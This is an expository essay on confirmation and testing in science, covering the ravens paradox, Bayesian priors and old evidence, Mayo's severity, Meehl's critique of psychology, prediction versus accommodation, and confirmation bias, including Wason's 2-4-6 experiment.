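Good also explained why this is surprising. If we already know that the bird is a crow, finding that it is black slightly favours the law, because the chance that it is black is 1 if the law is true and 1,000 in 1,001 if it is false. But picking a crow at all is strong evidence that we live in the world with more crows.

Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had used a great deal of information besides the black crow. Hempel's own claim was about an instance considered entirely by itself, and he still found that claim undeniable. Good answered by imagining a newborn baby with infinite intelligence but no experience. The baby thinks it very unlikely that crows exist, and so very likely that all crows are black, since a law about things that do not exist has no exceptions. Seeing a black crow should make the baby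 less confident of the law. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this unconvincing, though they think the philosopher Patrick Maher produced a sound counterexample in 2004.

Scientists always have some background knowledge, so Good's original case matters whatever the baby should think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives an example that needs no probabilities. The hypothesis is that everybody in a room will leave with somebody else's hat. If there are three people and two of them leave with each other's hats, each of the two is an instance of the hypothesis, but together they refute it, because the only hat left for the third person is his own.

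Most Bayesians accept that a white shoe can support the law that all ravens are black, but say that it usually gives less support than a black raven. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum suggested in 1940 that this is because there are far fewer ravens than things that are not black. Leavitt (1997) illustrates the idea in *Resolving Hempel's Raven Paradox* with two ravens and 98 birds that are not black. An investigator could prove the law by checking either group. Finding that one raven is black provides half of the evidence needed, while finding that one non-black bird is not a raven provides only 1/98 of it.

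Fitelson and Hawthorne calculate the difference for more realistic numbers. They assume that non-black things vastly outnumber ravens, by about the same proportion whether or not the law is true. The likelihood ratio for a black raven is then about 1/p times the ratio for a white shoe, where p is the probability that a raven would be black if the law were false. If p is 0.95, this factor is only about 1.05 for one raven and one shoe, but for a hundred of each it is 169. Some Bayesians make the stronger claim that a white shoe gives almost no support. They have to assume that whether the law is true hardly affects the chance that a random object is not black, and Peter Vranas found that they had given no good argument for this assumption.

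Sometimes, though, examining an object that is neither black nor a raven is a real test of the law. Sprenger imagines a grey bird that looks like a raven until a genetic analysis shows that it is a kind of crow. The analysis could have refuted the law, whereas looking at a shoe could not.

### Where the prior comes from

The doctor can use Bayes' theorem to revise her 0.3, but not to justify starting there. One reply is that the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a colleague begins at 0.03. After one recovery from the serious disease, the doctor is at 0.56 and the colleague at 0.08, but after ten in a row both are above 0.99. They come to agree because they accept the same likelihoods and neither began at zero, which no amount of evidence could raise.

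Evidence also cannot settle a disagreement between hypotheses that predict the same observations. "All ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite" make the same predictions about every raven examined before 2061. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so no number of ravens examined before then can favor either hypothesis over the other. A Bayesian who expects to see black ravens in 2062 does so because she thought the blite hypothesis less plausible to begin with. Sprenger accepts this and concludes that nobody can learn from experience without making some inductive assumptions. Bayesians therefore still face Hume's problem, because they need a reason to prefer priors on which the future resembles the past.

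Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, criticised several attempts to supply such a reason. Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher priors. Glymour replied that following this rule would require scientists to ignore their own experience, since few simple relations between measured quantities have survived continued investigation. Mary Hesse proposed that the next case is more likely than not to resemble the earlier ones. But suppose that y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2. The straight line y = 3x − 1 and the curve y = x² + 1 both fit. If x is 3 in the next measurement, Hesse's rule implies that y is more likely than not to be 8, as on the line, and also more likely than not to be 10, as on the curve. These cannot both be true, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

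Glymour also doubted that facts about people's degrees of belief explain why evidence is relevant. Observing one planet can test Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, but not his law relating the orbital periods of different planets to their distances from the sun. A Bayesian can say that astronomers' beliefs happened to respond to evidence in this way, but Glymour wanted to know why responding differently would be a mistake.

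### Evidence known before the theory

Scientists often support a new theory with old facts. Copernicus used observations that astronomers had made over many centuries, and Newton used Kepler's laws. In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century, and physicists found his argument extremely persuasive. Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble with such cases. If everyone is already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then also 1, and a theory that began at 0.3 stays at 0.3.

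One reply is to ask how probable the fact would have seemed to someone who did not know it. This is easy with a coin, because we can use the probabilities from before the toss. Glymour objected that there was no comparable moment when the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit became known. Le Verrier calculated the shift in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb obtained a substantially larger figure around 1890. Both used an approximation that nobody had proved sound, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by a different method only in 1912. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that it is hard to remove one fact from a person's knowledge without disturbing others, and that without the fact scientists might never have thought of the theory.

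Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that Einstein's confidence rose because he learned that his theory implied the known shift. A perfect reasoner would have seen this at once, but real scientists have to work it out. Garber showed that such a discovery could raise a theory's probability, and Richard Jeffrey tried to say when it would. Jeffrey assumed that a theory does not become less probable when scientists learn that it makes some definite prediction about the fact, whether right or wrong. John Earman noticed that, under this assumption, if a scientist at first thinks the theory equally likely to imply the fact or its opposite, discovering that it implies the fact must at least double its probability. This is impossible for any theory whose probability was already above 0.5.

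Sprenger combines the two replies. He considers the beliefs of a scientist who understands the theory but does not know all the past observations. He assumes that, if the theory is false, learning what it implies should not change how likely she thinks the fact is. If Steven has already cancelled his ski trip, for example, hearing that he would have bought a new jacket for it does not make the purchase more or less likely. With a further condition on how expected the fact is, Sprenger proves that discovering the connection between the theory and the fact raises the theory's probability. The more surprising the connection, the greater the rise, and there is none if the scientist adjusted the theory to fit the fact. Colin Howson argues that no solution of Garber's kind can work, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward one.

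Garber's proposal is a plausible account of why Einstein became more confident in 1915. It does not explain why the shift in Mercury's orbit is still evidence for relativity today, when physicists have long known that the theory implies it. To explain that, Bayesians need to ask how probable the shift would be if relativity were true, and how probable it would be if relativity were false, ignoring the fact that it has been observed. Scientists routinely make judgements like this. For example, a statistician who has seen a coin give nine heads in ten tosses can still calculate the chance of that result if the coin were fair.

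### Rival theories nobody has thought of

The doctor could find out how many patients recover without the drug, but a physicist has no such figure for how probable a result would be if Einstein's theory were false, because that possibility includes every other theory of gravitation, even those nobody has invented.

Suppose a theory has a prior of 0.3 and gives a result a probability of 0.9. Its known rivals have a combined prior of 0.5 and give the result a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.2 belongs to theories that nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how probable they would make the result. The theory's probability after a success is about 0.64 if they would make the result impossible, but only about 0.44 if they would make it certain. Glymour saw no Bayesian reason for leaving these theories out of the calculation. Leaving them out gives the same answer as assuming that they would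 all make the result impossible.

Bayesians can avoid the difficulty by comparing only the theories they know of. In this example, the odds of the theory against its known rivals are 3 to 5 before the test and 9 to 5 after it, whatever the unknown theories predict. But Bayesians cannot tell from these odds how probable the theory is.

Bayesians must also decide what to do when somebody thinks of a new theory. Demski observes in *Problem of Old Evidence* that they typically deal with old evidence by pretending that every hypothesis was available from the start. Scientists who have kept some probability in reserve can give part of it to the new theory, but Bayes' theorem does not determine how much. They must also reassess what their earlier successes support. The discovery of Neptune in 1846 supported Newton's theory against the rivals astronomers knew at the time, but did almost nothing to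 favour it over general relativity, which makes nearly the same prediction about Neptune and which nobody would think of for about another seventy years.

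## The view that only a test the theory could have failed counts as evidence

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, thinks scientists can do without the prior probabilities that Bayesians need, and can avoid the problem of unknown rival theories by testing narrower claims. She agrees with Bayesians that a successful test can be a good reason to accept a claim, but she requires the test to be what she calls severe.

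### The severity requirement

Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, a chapter of her book on statistics, says that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. This probability is the severity of the test. If the severity is low, the agreement is no evidence at all.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives the example of testing whether the average temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The test uses 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and their average is 152, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, at least 98 per cent of such samples would have given a lower average, so the claim that the water is above 150 degrees passes with a severity of 0.98. The same readings are a much poorer test of claims that the water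 is hotter still.

| Claim about the true temperature | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

If the temperature were exactly 153, the average would be above 152 about 84 per cent of the time, so the readings are almost no evidence that the water is warmer than 153. These figures describe how well the procedure would have caught a particular mistake, not the probability that a claim is true.

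In a 2025 paper, Mayo replies to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who had tried to define severity in Bayesian terms. She argues that likelihood ratios leave out how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis. Suppose a trial finds that a drug has no overall benefit, and the researcher then searches the data by age, sex and occupation until he finds a group in which treated patients did better. The likelihood ratio for "the drug helps this group" is the same whether he named the group before the trial or found it afterwards. Mayo thinks the evidence is weaker if he found it afterwards, because a long enough search would probably turn up some such group even if the drug were useless. A Bayesian can give the hypothesis a low prior, but Mayo replies that the fault is in the test, since the hypothesis itself may be quite plausible. She and the Bayesians disagree in the same way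 about researchers who stop collecting data once the result looks good.

She also objects to comparing two hypotheses when both may be wrong. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite likelihood ratio. But it hardly tests whether the figure is 90 per cent.

Both points apply to Paul the octopus. The hypothesis that he had foresight seems to have passed a test against random choice with a severity above 0.99. But he could have chosen non-randomly without foresight, for instance by preferring certain flags. And if a hundred aquariums had run the same test with animals that chose at random, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one animal would have got all seven matches right and become famous.

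### What Mayo keeps from Popper, and what she rejects

Mayo agrees with Popper that scientists learn by trying to refute their conjectures, that they want informative theories more than probable ones, and that passing an easy test is worth nothing. But she judges a test by whether it could have found flaws in the theory, not by whether the researcher sincerely tried to find them, so a scientist who hopes to be proved right can still run a severe test.

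Mayo rejects Popper's claim that surviving a severe test gives no reason to rely on a theory. Calling a test severe means that it would probably expose a false theory, which is a claim about the test's reliability. Popper could not make that claim without accepting some form of induction. Mayo (2006) complains that his followers recommend theories that have survived severe tests without showing that any method of testing is severe. She calls her own view a kind of induction. She thinks that statistics can supply the severe tests Popper lacked, and Popper once wrote to her, "I regret not studying statistics".

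Mayo also thinks refutation is rarely a matter of pure logic, and that scientists can often find out which assumption is wrong. Her example is kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, which spread when they ate the brains of dead relatives. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, but the agent behind kuru and similar diseases seemed to be a protein alone. Duhem would have pointed out that the error might lie in another assumption. But boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants destroy viruses and bacteria, and at least one of them should have destroyed this agent if it contained nucleic acid. None did, while substances that destroy proteins did.

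Mayo's standard is hard for a whole theory to meet. She treats the 1919 eclipse as a test of whether the sun bends starlight by more than 0.87 arcseconds, the figure that follows from Newton's physics. Physicists then had to rule out other explanations of the bending one by one, and they had no precise estimate of it until radio astronomers observed quasars in the 1960s. Van Dongen and his colleagues object that her method does not give strong evidence for a universal theory. Mayo accepts that at any stage scientists have severely tested only parts of a theory.

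### Why better measurement can make a test easier

The American psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that more precise experiments make tests harder for theories to pass in physics but easier in psychology.

Psychologists usually test a null hypothesis, such as that two groups do not differ. If a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the null is true, they call the result significant and reject the null. Their own theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher. But Meehl thought that a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is nearly always false, because almost everything about people is slightly related to everything else. He and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference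 and interest in woodworking, and found a significant relationship in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

If theories were paired with experiments at random, and every experiment involved some real difference, a theory that predicted the direction of the difference would be right half the time, even though it had nothing to do with the experiment. With measurements too crude to detect most differences, such a theory would get a significant result in its favour only about 5 per cent of the time, but this figure would rise towards 50 per cent as experiments improved. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

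If a true theory always passes a test and a worthless one passes half the time, the likelihood ratio for passing is only 2. By Bayes' theorem, passing would then raise a theory's probability from 0.3 to about 0.46.

Physicists more often predict a number. Suppose a quantity could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and a worthless theory's prediction is a random value in that range. If physicists can measure the quantity to within 1 either way, the theory passes about 20 per cent of the time. If they can measure it to within 0.01, it passes about 0.2 per cent of the time.

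Meehl admitted that his argument is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, though he thought it still held. The argument also concerns single predictions, whereas a worthless theory would correctly predict the direction of ten unrelated effects only about once in a thousand attempts. Such a record is evidence only if researchers also count the failures, and Meehl complained that psychologists explained theirs away by blaming auxiliary assumptions.

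Mayo thinks Meehl was wrong to blame the statistics. In her view, a significance test supports at most a claim about a difference, and the mistake is to treat it as support for a theory that would explain the difference. The step from the difference to the theory is sometimes small. If a farmer spreads fertiliser on plots chosen at random and those plots yield more, little else could have caused it. In Meehl's cases there are many other possible causes. By Mayo's own standard, a theory that would have passed half the time even if it were worthless has not passed a severe test, so she and Meehl disagree less about the evidence than about whether to blame the statistics.

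### Rejecting a hypothesis nobody believed

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related complaint about how researchers choose what to test in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science* (2014). He describes a researcher who believes that the menstrual cycle affects sexual display. She tests the null hypothesis that the day of the cycle is not correlated with the clothes women choose. When the data contradict it, she takes this as support for her own theory. She never believed the null hypothesis and has not put her own theory at risk, though she appears to be following Popper because she has tried to refute something. Gelman calls this confirmationist research. In falsificationist research, scientists derive precise predictions from the theory they favour and try to show that it is wrong.

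Mayo replied that she thought such researchers see themselves as falsificationists. They assume that they would not get significant results if their theory were false. One study reported that people who had unscrambled words about cleanliness judged immoral acts less harshly. But even if the effect is real, something other than feeling clean might have caused it. Gelman answered that when a replication fails, researchers of this kind give reasons why it does not count instead of welcoming it as a refutation.

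He accepts some confirmationist research. He thinks that most scientists do both kinds, and that it can make sense to look for support for a vague idea before making it precise enough to refute. He objects to researchers who stop at a significant result and no longer ask whether they measured the right thing.

It is harder to say what psychologists should do instead. Meehl doubted that they could yet make numerical predictions like those of physics. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, proposed that they decide beforehand how close a result must come to a prediction, so that a trivial difference could not decide the outcome just because the sample was huge. Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, advises researchers not to imitate physics but to build the best models they can, expect them to be wrong, and improve them as data accumulate.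 A late 2025 article in *American Scientist*, which draws on Mayo's idea of severity, recommends that scientists who disagree design a test together. Mayo welcomes the article in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*.

### Fitting a theory to facts already known

If a theory must risk failure to gain support, facts its author used to build it may seem to give it none. Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* a fact if someone designed it to fit that fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without being designed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

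Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme keep its central claims and alter the auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. Lakatos counted an alteration as progress if it led to the discovery of a new fact. Le Verrier's proposal of an extra planet met this standard with Neptune, which astronomers then found, but not with Vulcan, which they never found.

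At first Lakatos, like Popper, counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This would exclude Mercury's orbit as a success for Einstein, although he is usually said not to have used it in building his theory. John Worrall therefore asks whether the fact was needed to build the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands are evidence for that wavelength if the wave theory is right, but they do not support the theory, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. If physicists then use the calculated wavelength to predict the result of another experiment, a correct prediction does support the theory.

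Worrall can also explain why a fact known long before Copernicus supported his theory. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally if we are watching from a moving Earth that passes other planets. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an extra circle to each planet's path to get the same result.

Ronald Giere went further and argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it at all, since they had no chance of refuting it. Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who adds up her students' test scores and announces the average. She builds her claim from the scores, so it would fit them whatever they were. But if the average she announced were wrong, it would not fit the scores, so they are excellent evidence for it. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with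 later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so a researcher who picked them out afterwards would not have tested anything.

Patrick Maher gave an example that seems to favour prediction. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher explains this by saying that her success shows she has a reliable method. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference nearly disappears if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, because the pattern itself is then a reason to expect heads next.

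Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the appeal of prediction by the risk of fitting a theory to errors in the data. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each slightly wrong. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all of them, but only by following the errors, so it will usually predict the next measurement badly. The straight line misses most of the points but usually predicts better. Scientists who accommodate data, by building a theory to fit results they already have, may fit it to the errors, which scientists who predicted the data without seeing them cannot have done. Scientists can guard against this, for example by penalising a curve for each adjustable number. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to take such precautions.

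Accommodation may even have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that a scientist who already has a theory might fake data to support it, while nobody could have faked data to fit a theory that did not yet exist. He thinks prediction could still have advantages of its own.

### When most hypotheses are false

Bayesians object that judging a test by its severity ignores the base rate, which is the proportion of hypotheses that were true to begin with. Suppose scientists test 100,000 hypotheses, of which only 1 in 1,000 is true. Their test passes every true hypothesis and 5 per cent of the false ones, so 100 true hypotheses and 4,995 false ones pass. Only about 2 per cent of the hypotheses that pass are true, although each has passed a test that a false hypothesis would have failed 95 per cent of the time.

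Mayo can reply that she never claimed a well-tested hypothesis was probably true. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) says that wanting highly probable claims and wanting well-tested ones are different goals. She also treats a quantity such as the temperature of the water as fixed, and allows prior probabilities only in special cases where the quantity varies with some frequency. General relativity was not picked at random from a group of theories in which a known proportion were true. But a company that screens thousands of chemicals may know from experience that about one in a thousand works, and it would be foolish to ignore that rate.

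How a hypothesis came to people's attention matters too. If one team tests a thousand hypotheses and announces those that pass, the search will almost certainly produce some false successes, so Mayo would deny that the announced results had passed a severe test. Her objection doesn't apply if a thousand separate teams each test one hypothesis chosen in advance, because each test is then as severe as it seems, but most of the successes are still false.

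Collecting more data in each test does not necessarily solve the problem. If the water is at exactly 150 degrees, the claim that it is warmer than that will reach a severity of 0.95 one time in twenty, whether there are a hundred readings or a million. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that scientists must require higher severity as the sample grows if they are to settle on the truth in the long run.

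Repeating the test helps more, and Mayo follows the statistician Ronald Fisher in holding that one significant result is not enough. After a second independent test, the 100 true hypotheses remain with about 250 false ones, so 29 per cent of those remaining are true. After a third, the figure is 89 per cent. The tests have to be independent because a shared flaw could let the same false hypotheses through each time. If 1 hypothesis in 10 had been true at the start, the figure would have reached 98 per cent after two tests. So anyone deciding whether to believe a hypothesis after two successes still needs some idea of how common true ones are.

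## The charge that experiments run to confirm a belief are biased

Mayo judges a test by whether it could have exposed a false theory, regardless of what the researcher hoped to find. But researchers' hopes may affect which tests they run and how they interpret the results. Critics therefore argue that experiments run to support a belief are rarely severe tests of it.

1. A researcher believes a theory and hopes to support it.
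2. She chooses experiments that she expects to succeed, and many of them would succeed even if the theory were false.
3. Her experiments therefore seldom fail. When one does, she looks for a fault in the equipment or the procedure, but she does not check her successes in the same way.
4. She reports the successes and counts each one as support.
5. If the theory were false, she would have behaved in the same way and had nearly as many successes. Her record is therefore very weak evidence that the theory is true.

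She could do all this without lying or even noticing, but it can still greatly weaken her evidence. Suppose a true theory passes every test and a false one passes half the time. Ten passes in a row would raise a theory's probability from 0.3 to above 0.99. If the researcher explains away four out of every five failures and counts them as passes, a false theory would seem to pass 90 per cent of the time, and ten apparent passes in a row would raise the probability only to about 0.55.

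### Bacon, Chamberlin and Platt

Francis Bacon, in *Novum Organum* (1620), wrote that once people have adopted an opinion, they make everything else agree with it, and neglect or explain away whatever does not. He told the story of a man who was shown a picture in a temple of people who had made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck. When someone asked whether he now admitted the power of the gods, the man asked where he could see the people who had made vows and drowned. Bacon accused Aristotle of the same fault, saying that he reached his conclusions first and then bent his experiments to fit them.

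Bacon called it "childish" to generalise from favourable cases alone, since a single contrary case can overturn the conclusion. He recommended working by exclusion. To find out what heat is, for instance, an investigator should collect cases where heat is present, absent or varying, then reject any property that some hot thing lacks, that some cold thing has, or that increases as heat decreases. Dense bodies can be hot, so heat cannot consist in being thin like air. Bacon thought that after enough exclusions the investigator could affirm whatever was left. Popper also treated contrary cases as the most important, but he would not have accepted that inference, because the true explanation may not have been among those considered.

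The American geologist Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that scientists become biased through affection for their own theories. He compared a scientist who has thought of an original explanation to a fond parent. Without realising it, the scientist notices the facts that fit, neglects the others, and forces the theory and the facts to agree. Calling the theory tentative does not help if the scientist still looks at only part of the evidence. Chamberlin called a theory that has come to dominate a scientist's thinking in this way a "ruling theory".

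He was not satisfied with the remedies other scientists had tried. Some had given up theorising and simply collected facts, which he thought took the life out of research. Others used a single working hypothesis to guide their search for facts, but he thought they too easily became attached to it. He advised scientists to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that they would not become too fond of any one.

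This also helps when several explanations are partly right. Geologists disagreed about whether the basins of the Great Lakes were old river valleys with blocked outlets, hollows dug by glaciers, or places where the earth's crust had bent downwards. Chamberlin thought all three processes had contributed, and the real problem was to find out how much each had. A geologist who believed only in glaciers could find plenty of sound evidence for them and not look for the other causes.

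*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) combined Chamberlin's advice with Bacon's exclusions. John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. He thought the main reason was that their researchers regularly thought of several hypotheses, designed an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, carried it out cleanly, and began again with whatever remained. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl found that they separate.

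Platt told scientists to ask what experiment could disprove each theory and what hypothesis each experiment disproves. He also thought disagreements would become less personal if each scientist worked with several hypotheses instead of defending one.

Fudge writes in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* that Platt's paper still circulates in science departments and inspires young scientists. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* describes severe criticism of the paper for idealising the fields it held up as models. Platt supported his claim mostly with successes, such as Pasteur's and Röntgen's, whereas Bacon would have asked about scientists who used the method and failed. Platt acknowledged that easier problems, better-educated researchers and larger contracts also help a field, but he did not compare scientists who used his method with similar scientists who did not.

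### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested whether intelligent people look for evidence against their own guesses. He told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

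The rule was that the numbers must increase. Wason chose it because 2, 4, 6 suggests narrower rules, such as "add two each time". Someone who tests that guess with sets like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and could go on for ever without finding the mistake. Both rules allow 8, 10, 12, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Trying 1, 4, 9 would distinguish them, because only the correct rule allows it.

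Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. The students who got it right had tried more sets, and more often tried sets that did not fit the ideas they had written down.

| Average per student | Right first time (6 students) | Wrong first time (22 students) |
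|---|---|---|
| Sets tried before announcing a rule | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Share of sets that broke the hidden rule | 21% | 4% |
| Ratio of sets that conflicted with the student's reasons to sets that fitted them | 1.79 | 0.24 |

One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fit the rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She announced two more rules about evenly spaced numbers before she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer after 17 minutes. A 25-year-old whose first announced rule was right also began with evenly spaced numbers. But she then tried 6, 4, 2, which did not fit, and several unevenly spaced sets such as 8, 54, 98, which did.

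Wason concluded that most of the students had relied on confirming evidence, and that those who announced several wrong rules were unable or unwilling to test them. In 18 of the 22 wrong first announcements, the rule included the student's reason for choosing the first set. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, which reminded Wason of people who blame a failed spell on their pronunciation. He thought the task called for a willingness to falsify one's own ideas, as Popper had described.

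Wason considered other explanations. The students might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, or announced a rule in the hope of leaving sooner. Neither explanation works well for the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, since after the first they knew that several rules could fit and that a wrong answer would not end the session. But they also knew that Wason would tell them if they were wrong, so they could test a rule by announcing it. Wason thought this motive unlikely, because they could easily have tried a set that broke the rule. He added that in real life there is no authority to ask.

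Many of the students recovered from their mistakes. Thirteen announced just one wrong rule, and ten of them gave the correct one next. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses Wason's ratio to measure confirmation bias in language models, reports that 21 students eventually found the rule. This kind of problem is also difficult for language models. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 of them on similar games about the meanings of words, and none came close to the best possible performance, though models trained to reason generally did better.

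In 1962 N. E. Wetherick objected that a set of numbers does not show what the person who chose it was trying to do. In Nickerson's example, a student might choose 3, 5, 7 hoping to confirm "add two each time", or to rule out "even numbers". Wason had asked for reasons, but one student wrote "to test this theory", which leaves unclear what answer she hoped for.

The students also began the experiment with no theory of their own to defend. So Wason found, at most, that people have a habit of testing an idea on cases that fit it, and they may do this without wanting to protect the idea. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later argued that this habit is often a good one, and that it fails in Wason's experiment because the hidden rule is broader than people's guesses.

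### Famous scientists

Unlike Wason's students, scientists often have a theory to defend, and Nickerson describes several who seem to have favoured theirs. Michael Faraday tended to look for evidence for a new idea and ignore contrary results until he understood the phenomenon fairly well. Louis Pasteur was so sure that life does not arise spontaneously that he treated any experiment suggesting otherwise as flawed and would not publish it. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, published only 58 of his 107 observations and left out those that did not fit his hypothesis. Lord Kelvin never accepted that atoms have parts, though he lived until 1907, some years after J. J. Thomson's work on the electron.

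Nickerson's examples even include the 1919 eclipse test, which was Popper's model of a risky test. Eddington's measurements were poor, and Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argue that he used Einstein's theory to decide which photographs to count. If they are right, the test was less severe than Popper believed, because Eddington might have found a way for a false theory to pass too.

Later and better observations agreed with Einstein, Pasteur was right about spontaneous generation, and electrons do have a fixed charge. These cases therefore do not show that one-sided scientists usually reach false conclusions. They also cannot show how common the bias is, because Nickerson chose them to illustrate it. But a method that led to the right answer in these cases may still be unreliable. In 1903 the French physicist Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and other physicists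 reported confirming it. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* recounts how sceptics then went to watch the experiment and concluded that the observers had been mistaken.

### Motive, choice of test, reading and report

Someone who calls an experiment biased may be objecting to the researcher's motive, her choice of test, how she interpreted the result, or what she reported.

Scientists who admit to wanting to confirm a belief are easy to find. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists involved in the Apollo moon landing, and in the first round all of them thought the idea of an emotionally disinterested scientist was naive. One said that most scientists "have theories and are looking for data to support them". Another thought that every idea needs a defender, or it may be abandoned too soon. We cannot tell from these interviews whether the scientists' results were any worse. That would require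 comparing researchers who hope for a result with researchers who do not, when both use the same method.

We can judge a choice of test without knowing what the researcher wanted, by asking how likely the result would have been if the theory were false. A physicist who believed Einstein could have chosen the 1919 eclipse test because she expected it to succeed, and still have put his theory at risk. The second step of the argument against her therefore needs evidence that people who thought the theory false would have expected the same result, not just that she expected success.

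Psychologists can show that belief affects how people read results by giving the same data to people with different beliefs. They can also compare measurements made by people who know which result would favour the hypothesis with measurements made by people who don't. Pasteur's behaviour is harder to interpret, because an experiment that contradicts a well-supported theory often contains a mistake. If he had accepted equally careless experiments that agreed with him, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

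Readers sometimes cannot tell from a report alone that it is one-sided. Millikan's 58 observations would look the same if he had never made the other 49. Readers also could not tell that a researcher had searched through many groups of patients before reporting the one in which a drug seemed to work.

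## The defence that looking where a theory predicts success is often the better test

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that a researcher can expect a test to succeed and still have chosen the test most likely to prove her wrong. This answers the charge that a researcher who picks experiments she expects to succeed is protecting her theory. Popper and Platt had told scientists to look for observations that would refute their hypotheses. Psychologists after Wason counted how often people tested cases where the hypothesis predicts no effect, and assumed that testing such cases was the same as looking for refutations.

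Suppose an astronomer has a theory about which kinds of star have planets. She runs a positive test if she points her telescope at a star that should have them, and a negative test if she picks one that should have none. Either test can contradict her theory, because the first star may have no planets and the second may have some. In many different experiments, people mostly run positive tests. Klayman and Ha thought people do this by default, especially when a problem is abstract or hard to keep in mind, rather than because they have worked out that it is a good policy. They thought the habit persists because it usually works well enough.

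### How a guess can overlap the truth

Whether a test can expose a mistake depends on how the cases the hypothesis covers overlap with the cases that really have the property. There are five possibilities, which the table illustrates using a guess many of Wason's students made, that each number must be two more than the last.

| How the guess relates to the hidden rule | Example of a hidden rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
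|---|---|---|---|
| The guess is too narrow | Increasing numbers | Never | Yes, with 2, 4, 7 |
| The two partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Yes, with 4, 6, 2 |
| The guess is too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Never |
| They have nothing in common | Decreasing numbers | Always | Yes, with 6, 4, 2 |
| They are the same | Numbers that go up by two | Never | Never |

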